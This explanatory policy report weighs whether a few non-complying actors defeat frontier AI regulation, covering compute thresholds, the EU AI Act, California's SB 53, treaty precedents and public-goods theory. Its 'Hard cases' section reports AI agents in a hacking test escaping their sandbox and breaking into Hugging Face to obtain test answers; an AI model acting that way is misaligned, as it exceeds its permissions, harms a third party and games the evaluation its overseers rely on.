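# Whether a minority of non-complying actors defeats regulation of frontier AI

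## Frontier AI, the rules proposed for it, and the kinds of non-compliance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build most of the West's frontier models, and companies such as DeepSeek build China's. Since 2023 governments have begun to write rules for these models, mainly because they fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. A common objection is that such rules fail if even one capable actor ignores them, and that those who obey then fall behind. To judge this objection, one has to know what the rules require and who would count as breaking them.

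### How developers build a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and links them in a data centre, which supplies the power, cooling and fast connections they need to work together on a single training run. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across nearly the whole public internet, and each error shifts the weights a little. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further with smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of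 millions or billions of dollars and count five to ten American firms that build them.

Compute is the processing power this takes. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full use would need about twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because no data centre keeps its chips fully busy.

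After training, the developer tests the model and often uses it internally before anyone outside the company sees it. The developer then releases it in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor what customers do and cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, in which case anyone can download, run and alter the open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

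### Compute, developer or use

A law on frontier AI needs a criterion for whom it covers, and most laws so far use training compute. Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will take before starting it, and few can afford a run large enough to concern regulators. A compute threshold therefore places the burden on a handful of firms and exempts the rest.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a poor one that is getting worse. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its gains came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. It is also unclear whether the count should include failed runs or the compute used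 to generate synthetic training data. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes synthetic data generation in the total. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer who wants to stay just under a threshold therefore has some room to choose what to count.

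Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer than the model. A regulator would supervise the whole of any firm that spends, say, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, including things that no property of a model captures, such as how the firm guards algorithmic secrets or vets its staff. Companies change more slowly than models, so the spending threshold would need less updating. But it only works on firms whose accounts a regulator can read, so it would miss a secret state project that publishes none.

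The remaining option is to regulate use, so that the law applies to whoever uses the model, such as a bank, a hospital or a criminal. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model's worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, where users can neither see nor fix them. A rule on use would also have many millions of potential violators, some of whom would certainly break it, while a compute threshold has perhaps a dozen or two.

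### The thresholds in existing law

The best-known American compute threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that most state bills still use it as their reference point.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status | Main duties |
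|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (a guide only) | Applies since August 2025 | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents |
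| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 | Report the largest training runs and their safety tests to the federal government |

Two thresholds are now in force, 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in California. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model above the European threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though its developer can contest this and ask to be released from the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's law excludes any model below its threshold, however capable. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. No Anthropic or Google model is among the three, more likely because outsiders lack the figures than because those companies use less compute for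 training.

None of these laws prohibits training a model, whatever its size. They require paperwork, testing and disclosure, which burden a large developer somewhat but hardly put it behind its competitors. Some proposals go much further. The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, would prohibit the largest training runs. The objection that developers who comply will fall behind is far stronger against such a prohibition than against a duty to publish a safety framework.

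### Five kinds of non-compliance

In this report, non-compliance means doing what the rules forbid or failing to do what they require, whether or not the actor ever accepted them. An actor that does either is a defector. This definition is broader than the legal one, under which a state cannot violate a treaty it never signed. The objection about defectors needs the broader definition because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its builder never agreed to the rules. No treaty yet limits frontier AI, so the clearest examples of non-compliance by states come from weapons agreements.

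A state may choose not to join a treaty. India never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not breach it by testing a bomb. A non-party does not have to make declarations or admit inspectors under the treaty, but its position is public, so the members can plan around it.

A state may also join a treaty and covertly violate it, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large biological weapons programme while party to the treaty that banned such weapons. The violator still claims to comply, and the other parties keep restraining themselves because they believe everyone else is too. Verification, which means gathering evidence on whether parties keep the rules, exists mainly for this case.

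A party can also leave a treaty openly, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Such a state becomes a non-party, but unlike one that never joined, it keeps whatever equipment and knowledge it gained as a member. Because it announces its withdrawal, the other parties at least know when to become concerned.

A company that breaks its own country's law is in a weaker position than any of these states, because the government can use courts, subpoenas and, under SB 53, civil penalties against it, though it must first detect the violation. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's State Assembly, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

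Last, a small group may take a model that someone else released and use it for harm. The group needs no large training run, so it falls below the compute thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that whoever modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Stripping the safeguards out of a downloaded model with a little fine-tuning uses far less. Criminal law applies to what the group does with the model, but the rules for frontier developers do not apply to the group.

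### Hard cases

Four situations fit the definition badly. In each, it helps to ask whether somebody chose to do what a rule forbade, which would make them a defector. If everybody complied and harm still occurred, the rule failed, and catching more defectors would not have helped.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. A promise that a company can rewrite at will is barely a rule, so rewriting it doesn't count as non-compliance. SB 53 changes this only a little. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, so a company that quietly ignores its own framework breaks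 the law. But the company may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can lawfully drop a pause pledge. This is a weakness of the rule, which leaves much of its content to the companies it governs.

Moving abroad does not in itself free a developer from the EU's duties, which apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is established. A foreign firm must also appoint a representative in the Union. If a firm moves and keeps selling in Europe without doing what the Act requires, it is an ordinary lawbreaker. If it 

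gives up the European market and moves to a country without rules to train a model that its old country would have forbidden, it breaks no law. It is still a defector in the broad sense, but only its new host government has direct power over it, so in practice the problem is the same as that of a state that never joined. Market access is also limited as a lever because a model that its owner uses only for research at home never enters the European market but could still do damage in Europe.

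Lawful open-weight releases are difficult in a different way, because two actors share the responsibility. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from part of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Suppose a developer tests such a model, reduces the risks it finds, and publishes the weights, and a year later a criminal group uses them to attack a hospital. If the developer did what the Act required, only the group is a defector. Whether the rule also failed depends on what the testing had to cover. Testing the model only with its safeguards on does not show what it can do once someone removes them.

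The hardest case has already happened, at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing AI models. In July 2026 its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into the company. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known that month. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. KQED notes that the staff had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

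SB 53 does not ban tests like the one OpenAI ran, but it does require developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which it recognises four kinds. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reads the law as excluding the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are more convincing: the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. They think the incident is more likely to be exempt from reporting because it did not meet the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. California's emergency office, which receives these reports, told the August hearing that the breach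 "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

On those facts the breach was a failure of the rule, because it would have happened even if everyone had complied fully with SB 53. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to attack anyone, and as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, no human had expressly told the agents to break out or to target Hugging Face. OpenAI has since called for a stronger version of the law.

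But the description of OpenAI as a complying developer is now in dispute. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping well before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The public evidence cannot settle this yet, partly because the outside researchers whom OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, as Mission Local reports. If the court sides with Bonta, OpenAI will count as having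 broken its own state's law, though that law will be a general one on nuisance and business conduct that long predates any California statute on frontier AI.

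## The argument that one defector is enough

Politicians and think tanks usually state the objection about defectors in a sentence or two. The full argument has five premises and two conclusions.

1. Some actor will not comply with the rules.
2. That actor can build AI with the dangerous capability.
3. Nobody will find the actor and stop it in time.
4. Its breach alone causes the harm that the rules exist to prevent, or wins it a lasting lead.

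Therefore the rules do not prevent the harm.

5. Those who comply bear a cost.

Therefore the rules leave those who comply worse off.

The first four premises must all hold for the same actor. Many criminal groups would ignore a rule on frontier AI, and a handful of companies could build a dangerous model, but it does not follow that any actor is both willing to break the rule and able to build such a model.

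The "or" in premise 4 also matters. Suppose the rules exist to stop someone from making a biological weapon with AI. A rival state breaks the rules and gets ahead, but no attack ever happens. The compliers may regret agreeing to them, but the harm has not occurred, so the first conclusion is false.

None of these premises is certain. If each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. A 41% chance of a man-made pandemic is appalling, but it isn't an argument against rules if the chance would be higher without them.

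### Futility, disadvantage and perversity

Opponents of regulation draw three different conclusions from these premises, sometimes in the same paragraph. Each conclusion relies on a different subset of the premises and at least one claim that is not on the list.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Further claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Futility: the rules change nothing | 1, 2, 3 and the "harm" half of 4 | The harm comes as soon, and is as large, as it would without rules |
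| Disadvantage: the rules hand the lead to rivals | 1, 2, 5 and the "lead" half of 4; from 3, only that nobody stops the rival | The rules cost compliers more time than they are ahead |
| Perversity: the least careful actor ends up in front | The same as for disadvantage | The defector is less careful than the compliers |

The claim that regulation is futile is the hardest to establish, because a rule that fails to prevent a harm may still delay or reduce it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object that this only delayed the offensive capability. But software makers can fix flaws during a delay, so the delay is useful even if every attacker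 eventually gets a similar model.

Actors that comply with regulation could be at a disadvantage to a rival that doesn't, even if AI never hurt anyone. The rival doesn't have to hide, since a state that never joined a treaty can openly overtake the members. But this requires that compliance slow the compliers down, and a fine or a reporting duty mainly costs them money.

The perversity argument assumes that actors who ignore a safety rule care less about safety than those who comply. That is probably true, at least among companies under the same law. The assumption is weaker for states, since a government may refuse a treaty because it distrusts the inspectors and still be cautious with its own models.

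Someone who claims both that a rule is futile and that it puts the wrong actor in the lead must mean by "futile" only that the harm still happens, because a rule that changed nothing could not affect who leads.

### Who makes the argument

President Trump made the disadvantage version of the argument in an interview published as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The network broadcast it on 8 November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Asked whether America should accept the risks of AI in order to beat China, Trump called the risks manageable and, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him, said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position".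 In September he had gone further, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), and suggested that winning the race would itself help to address the risks.

Trump's remark that China has no guardrails is wrong about Chinese law. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, though they put no limit on training compute. Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026), an Arabic report on the interview, gives his more useful estimate that China is about a year behind. If that estimate is right and China carried on at the same pace, it would draw level after twelve months if American developers stopped altogether. If a rule slowed American developers by a quarter, the gap would close by one month in every four, and China would need four years. If a rule took up two weeks of their work a year,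 China would need about a quarter of a century. China could speed up, or slow down if its progress depends on copying American models. Still, on Trump's figure, disclosure duties like California's pose little threat to the American lead.

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes the argument most fully in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), which he wrote for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. He does not object to rules on how banks or hospitals use AI, which he considers workable, but he sees three obstacles to regulation meant to hold back the development of more capable models worldwide.

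Koonin calls the first of them the verification problem. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites, seismic stations and air samples can reveal. A biological programme leaves fewer signs, but it may still have to order DNA that a supplier can screen, or run trials on animals. In Koonin's view, an AI programme gives inspectors nothing comparable. A data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather, anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds, and a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

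That last claim is too strong for frontier AI. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented machines. Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. This is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Few credit cards have a high enough limit to pay for a run of 10^26 operations. Koonin's other point, that outsiders cannot see what the chips are computing, applies to large data centres as well as small ones.

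In his self-interest problem, Koonin argues that states comply with agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more. He points to the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, whose signatories withdrew, quietly revised their targets or kept emitting. He expects the temptation to defect to be greater with frontier AI because it also brings military power. In his view, the burden would also fall unevenly. Democracies would comply visibly because their courts and press would hold them to it, while closed authoritarian states could choose whether to comply. A treaty would then restrain the competitors of the states that worry him most.

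The beneficial-applications problem is about domestic politics. Most countries that accept nuclear restraint give up only a bomb they do not have, but restraint on AI would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher harvests. Koonin doubts that any administration could keep this up for long. That is a good reason to expect non-compliance, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that democracies would be stuck obeying while others raced ahead. If voters soon forced democracies out of the treaty, it would fail without doing them much lasting damage.

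Koonin draws the perversity conclusion from this. He calls a rule that slows Western developers without equally slowing others "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He wants American and allied labs to stay ahead because, he says, they have "genuine safety research cultures" and some duty of openness. He gives little evidence that they are more careful than other developers. Four leading Western labs have retreated from their promises to pause, which makes this assumption harder to take for granted, though it doesn't make other developers any safer.

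Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, make a narrower claim about China. They think China favours international rules on AI because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down, and because it "intends to cheat". They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies ignore it. As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

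These precedents make cheating plausible, but they cannot establish what Beijing intends to do about an AI treaty that nobody has yet written. The German case also points to a different weakness from the one the paper stresses. According to the paper, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and lacked the will to act, so better inspectors would have told them nothing new.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, considers open withdrawal from a treaty as well as secret cheating. Its first precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The limits held for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew and built as it liked, while the others had spent years designing their fleets around the treaty. The second precedent is the Soviet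 biological weapons programme, which R Street considers the worse failure because the compliant countries did not see it coming. Japan had given notice in December 1934, two years before its withdrawal took effect, so its rivals had time to respond.

R Street advises talking to China but signing nothing binding. It supports hotlines, regular dialogue and voluntary norms because none of these would hold American developers back. Voluntary norms avoid putting those developers at a disadvantage only because anyone can ignore them without penalty. A government that follows this advice accepts that it will not constrain a determined defector.

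The argument can also apply when neither side intends to cheat. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes the objection that the United States and China could not sustain a pause in frontier training because each is too afraid of falling behind the other. Both might prefer restraint and still abandon it out of fear. Evidence that the other side had really stopped could prevent this, but it would not change the mind of a government that always meant to cheat.

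### Why neither power accepts enforceable terms

So far the argument has assumed a treaty that someone might break. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, doubts that the two leading AI powers would agree to one with enforceable terms. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and it currently prefers to shield them from regulation. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments also hope AI will give them an advantage their rival cannot match. Smaller countries mostly want access to the technology, so they do not press for strict rules. Chatham House expects lasting international governance to come, if at all, after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating.

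If this is right, the rules would fail simply because the United States and China were both outside them. The non-parties would control almost all frontier development, so they could hardly count as a minority. That failure would not be evidence about whether one defector can wreck an agreement that everyone else keeps.

The two obstacles are also not fixed. The American obstacle is current policy, which another administration could reverse. The Chinese obstacle concerns a particular kind of inspection, and it might not apply to inspectors who counted chips or measured electricity use without examining the models. Chatham House limits its verdict to present conditions.

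Enforcement can be difficult at home, even though a government already has the legal power to act there. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Chatham House argues that regulators with so much less money largely have to rely on what developers choose to report. A company that broke the law could therefore go unnoticed for some time, even in a country whose courts would readily punish it.

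### A disagreement about who could defect

Koonin agrees with Dodge and Hochberg's National Institute article that a broad treaty would be a mistake, but they differ sharply over who could build frontier AI outside it. Koonin says dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions are pursuing the technology with published methods and chips that anyone can buy. Dodge and Hochberg think that the United States and its allies control the advanced chips and the machines for making them, and that with strict export controls this advantage might last up to ten years. They want Washington to deny these inputs to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea unilaterally.

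It is hard to see how both could be right. If Washington can keep advanced chips from its adversaries, then many potential defectors lack the means to build a dangerous model, and the same controls could support a treaty. If the chips are as easy to get as Koonin supposes, trying to deny them to adversaries will not preserve the American lead either. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that a treaty still fails because nobody can verify it. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely drafted the passage making that case, from a conversation with one of them. That does not refute the argument, but the passage mostly asserts that inspectors could not check chips, weights or electricity, and does not examine any actual proposal for checking them.

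A defector might also steal a model it could not build. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the safety researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center, Christiano says that China could steal the weights of a highly advanced American model. American labs would then be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own systems going wrong. He concludes that the labs should pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He shares the critics' fear of a rival catching up but uses it to argue for more restraint, because a rival may also gain from any advance the labs leave unprotected.

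### The reply from ordinary law

Every country has a law against murder, and hardly anyone thinks the law is useless because some people break it. Its value depends on how many more people would die without it. One could judge rules on AI in the same way, by how much harm they prevent rather than by whether everyone obeys them.

Critics of AI treaties accept imperfect compliance in policies they like. Koonin grants that Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded nuclear inspectors for a time and that states have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet he calls each arms-control regime "not nothing". Dodge and Hochberg cite a criminal case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They take these leaks as a reason to enforce export controls more strictly.

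The comparison with murder works because the harm adds up victim by victim, so a law that deters nine would-be murderers out of ten prevents most of the deaths. Much AI-assisted fraud adds up the same way, but the harm from an engineered pandemic, or from an AI system that its developer can no longer control, may not. If any one of ten developers would cause the whole disaster, stopping nine of them achieves nothing except perhaps a delay, even though 90% compliance would be a great success for most laws. The comparison still partly holds if a defector might fail, because fewer attempts then mean a lower chance of disaster.

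Murder is also a poor comparison because obeying the law does not make anyone lose a race to a murderer. Doping in sport is closer. When testing is patchy, a ban puts honest athletes at a disadvantage against cheats, but without the ban many more of their competitors would dope. Showing that a rule on AI leaves compliers worse off requires comparing their position under the rule with their position if nobody were restrained, including rivals who would have followed the rule. Comparing compliers only with the defector shows that defecting brings an advantage, but not that compliers would be better off without the rule.

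Koonin's own proposals suggest that he cares more about how much compliers must give up than about perfect compliance. He favours narrow agreements banning AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons, or that attack the command of nuclear forces, even though a single breach could be catastrophic. The banned systems have few good uses, so compliers would give up almost nothing, and he thinks parts of the ban are verifiable.

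### What to measure

Each premise depends on a quantity that one could estimate, at least roughly.

| Premise | What to measure | The premise fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some actor will not comply | What a capable actor gains from a breach, against the penalty it expects | Every capable actor expects to lose by it |
| 2. It can reach the dangerous capability | The compute it can get outside the rules, against the compute the capability takes | It cannot get enough, and cannot steal or download a finished model |
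| 3. Nobody finds and stops it in time | Time to detect the breach plus time to stop it, against the time from its start to the harm | Detection and response together take less time |
| 4. Its breach alone causes the harm, or wins a lasting lead | The share of the total harm that one defector can cause; for a lead, how long it lasts | The share is small, and others soon catch up |
| 5. Those who comply bear a cost | Money spent and months of progress lost | The cost is negligible; for the disadvantage version, if it is shorter than the compliers' lead |

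A defector that has to hide faces a tradeoff between the second and third quantities. A frontier training run takes enough chips that someone may notice the buildings, power and suppliers it needs, while a project small enough to escape notice may never reach the dangerous capability. The argument therefore requires a project large enough to be dangerous but small enough to miss. Better algorithms make such a project more likely because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A state that has openly stayed out of the agreement has no need to hide, so the time to detect it is close to zero and the outcome depends on whether anyone can make it stop.

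## Harms that one actor can cause alone and harms that take many

According to Premise 4, a single breach is enough to cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent, or to give the defector a lasting lead. This is true of only some harms. Economists can tell which ones using a distinction they developed for public goods, which are things like clean air that benefit everyone, including people who didn't help provide them.

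Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to the usual assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount, as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

| Type of good | What decides the outcome | Everyday example | Global example |
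|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The sum of all contributions | Saving water in a drought | Slowing climate change |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | Keeping the front door of a block of flats locked | Eradicating polio |
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | Someone in a crowd phoning for an ambulance | Deflecting an asteroid |

Monaco can emit as much carbon as it likes without much effect on the climate, but a single country where polio still circulates can reinfect the others. These global examples come from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which Anomaly (2009) reviewed.

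A weakest-link harm occurs in full if any one actor fails to prevent it, while an aggregate harm, such as murder or fraud, grows with the number of actors who contribute to it.

Hirshleifer argued that people leave the work to others least when a single shirker can ruin the result for everyone (the weakest-link rule) and most when one person's effort can be enough for everyone (the best-shot rule). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. A resident who leaves a building's front door open exposes their own flat too, whereas a bystander at an accident can hope that somebody else will phone for the ambulance.

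This result is mildly encouraging for AI treaties, because a government that believes an uncontrollable AI system would kill its own citizens has a selfish reason not to build one. But the result assumes that everyone wants to prevent the harm, so it doesn't apply to a group that wants a pandemic or to a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom thinks, somebody would have destroyed one city after another out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would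 happen.

His hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. Motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

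Bostrom sorts possible vulnerabilities by how they lead to disaster. In "easy nukes", so many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will. In "safe first strike", only a few powerful states can, but each has a strong incentive to attack before the others do. "Worse global warming" needs no powerful actor, because millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment destroys the planet by accident, and even perfectly coordinated governments would have approved it.

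He also compares two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year of work. One produces a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and the other produces a germ that can kill billions from a single release. Most cities would probably survive the first technology, but the second would probably end civilisation within a few years. Since the work is equally hard in both cases, the outcomes differ only because one success does far more damage with the germ.

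The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see any data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do, partly because heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson was writing in 2018, so this is weak evidence about what current AI models allow. He also worries that extreme cases make bad law. One can imagine unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent and others that it would cause, such as a world tyranny, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

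Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that technology is not that random and that researchers could map in advance where the dangerous inventions lie. Rules on frontier AI depend on a map of this kind, since a threshold is useful only if somebody can roughly tell which models will be dangerous. Ćirković also thinks the number of people who want destruction is not fixed, because totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of them. His main example, however, is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel.

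Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation would lower the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands. Halving the number helps only if the number needed lies between the old figure and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in that gap is between 5% and 10%.

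Other critics object to the remedy Bostrom describes, in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and officers watch for preparations for mass murder. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see such planetary surveillance as a warning of where this thinking leads, and fear that a few powerful states would pursue their own interests in the name of humanity. Bostrom admits that he has written almost nothing about the downsides. Surveillance of everyone is necessary only if anyone can get the ingredients. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so it is more like enriching uranium than collecting glass and batteries. That would change if a model that runs on ordinary computers became dangerous enough.

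### The unilateralist's curse

A defector need not be malicious or even selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that all want what is best for the world and could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one is more optimistic and goes ahead. That one country has decided for everyone, and the most optimistic judgement in a group is usually too optimistic.

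In the paper's model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. The paper's historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. The release of open-weight models has the same structure. If several developers have similar models and all but one consider release too dangerous, the remaining developer can still release its model.

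Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which well-meaning actors should become less willing to act alone, by sharing information, discounting their own optimism or deferring to a vote. The curse also applies in reverse, when any one actor can block something good. A treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it lets the most pessimistic government block it, which is a reason not to draft an AI treaty that way.

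The paper itself raises the main objection, that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis and argues that society already discourages dissent enough. A commenter on the post points out that the paper's model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, which is doubtful for the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret.

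In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) sensibly divides the cases by whether safeguards exist. Society often benefits from letting optimists try. A chemist may forward a doubtful drug molecule, for example, because years of testing will catch the side effects. The curse matters where there are no such safeguards, which he thinks is most likely with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future AI combines all three. He also concedes that weapons technology calls for caution, but thinks that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of that problem.

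### How the number of capable actors changes the risk

The calculation behind the curse works for breaches of any motive. Suppose n actors are capable of a breach, and each has a probability p of committing one over some period. The chance that a given actor does not is 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is

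1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Capable actors | Chance that each commits a breach | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |

With a hundred capable actors, a breach is likely even though each of them is 99% likely not to cause one. A rule that cuts the number to five lowers the risk to 5%, even if those five are no less likely to cause a breach than before. The last row covers the case where the remaining five are unusually determined. Even if each is five times as likely to cause a breach, the risk is little more than a third of the risk with a hundred actors.

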